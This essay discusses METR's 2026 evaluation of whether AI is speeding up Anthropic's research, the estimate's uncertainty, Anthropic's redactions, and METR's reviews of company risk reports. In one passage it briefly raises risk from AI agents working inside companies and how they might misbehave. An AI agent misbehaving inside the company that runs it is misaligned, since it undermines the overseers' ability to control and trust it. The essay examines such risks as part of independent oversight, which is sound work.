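The companies that build the newest AI systems own much of the information about them, so outside evaluators need permission to examine it. Some evaluators received permission in 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This bears on the step in the argument about AI risk where each improvement makes the next one easier, a positive feedback. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On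 the simplest reading, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The estimate is less certain than the headline figure suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Many of the tests had clear right answers, unlike much real work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than one about well-defined tasks. A doubled pace also doesn't establish runaway acceleration, which would require each speed-up to cause another at least as large. METR measured one speed-up, although it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

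Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That concern is sensible if one thinks AI is advancing too fast, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's business.

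The arrangement was better than the decades of secrecy around Livermore's 1983 study of nuclear winter, because METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list what it could and could not discuss. METR has also been willing to disagree with the company. In May, it wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on an employee survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

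Redactions on this scale can be avoided. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the group study the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. METR did not have to leave out anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than how its agents might misbehave.

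METR's record is a reason to trust that it reported honestly on what it saw, but it could still have misread the evidence. METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. A second group with the same access could make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two differed widely, readers would learn how much the estimates depend on interpretation, even if Anthropic never released the data.
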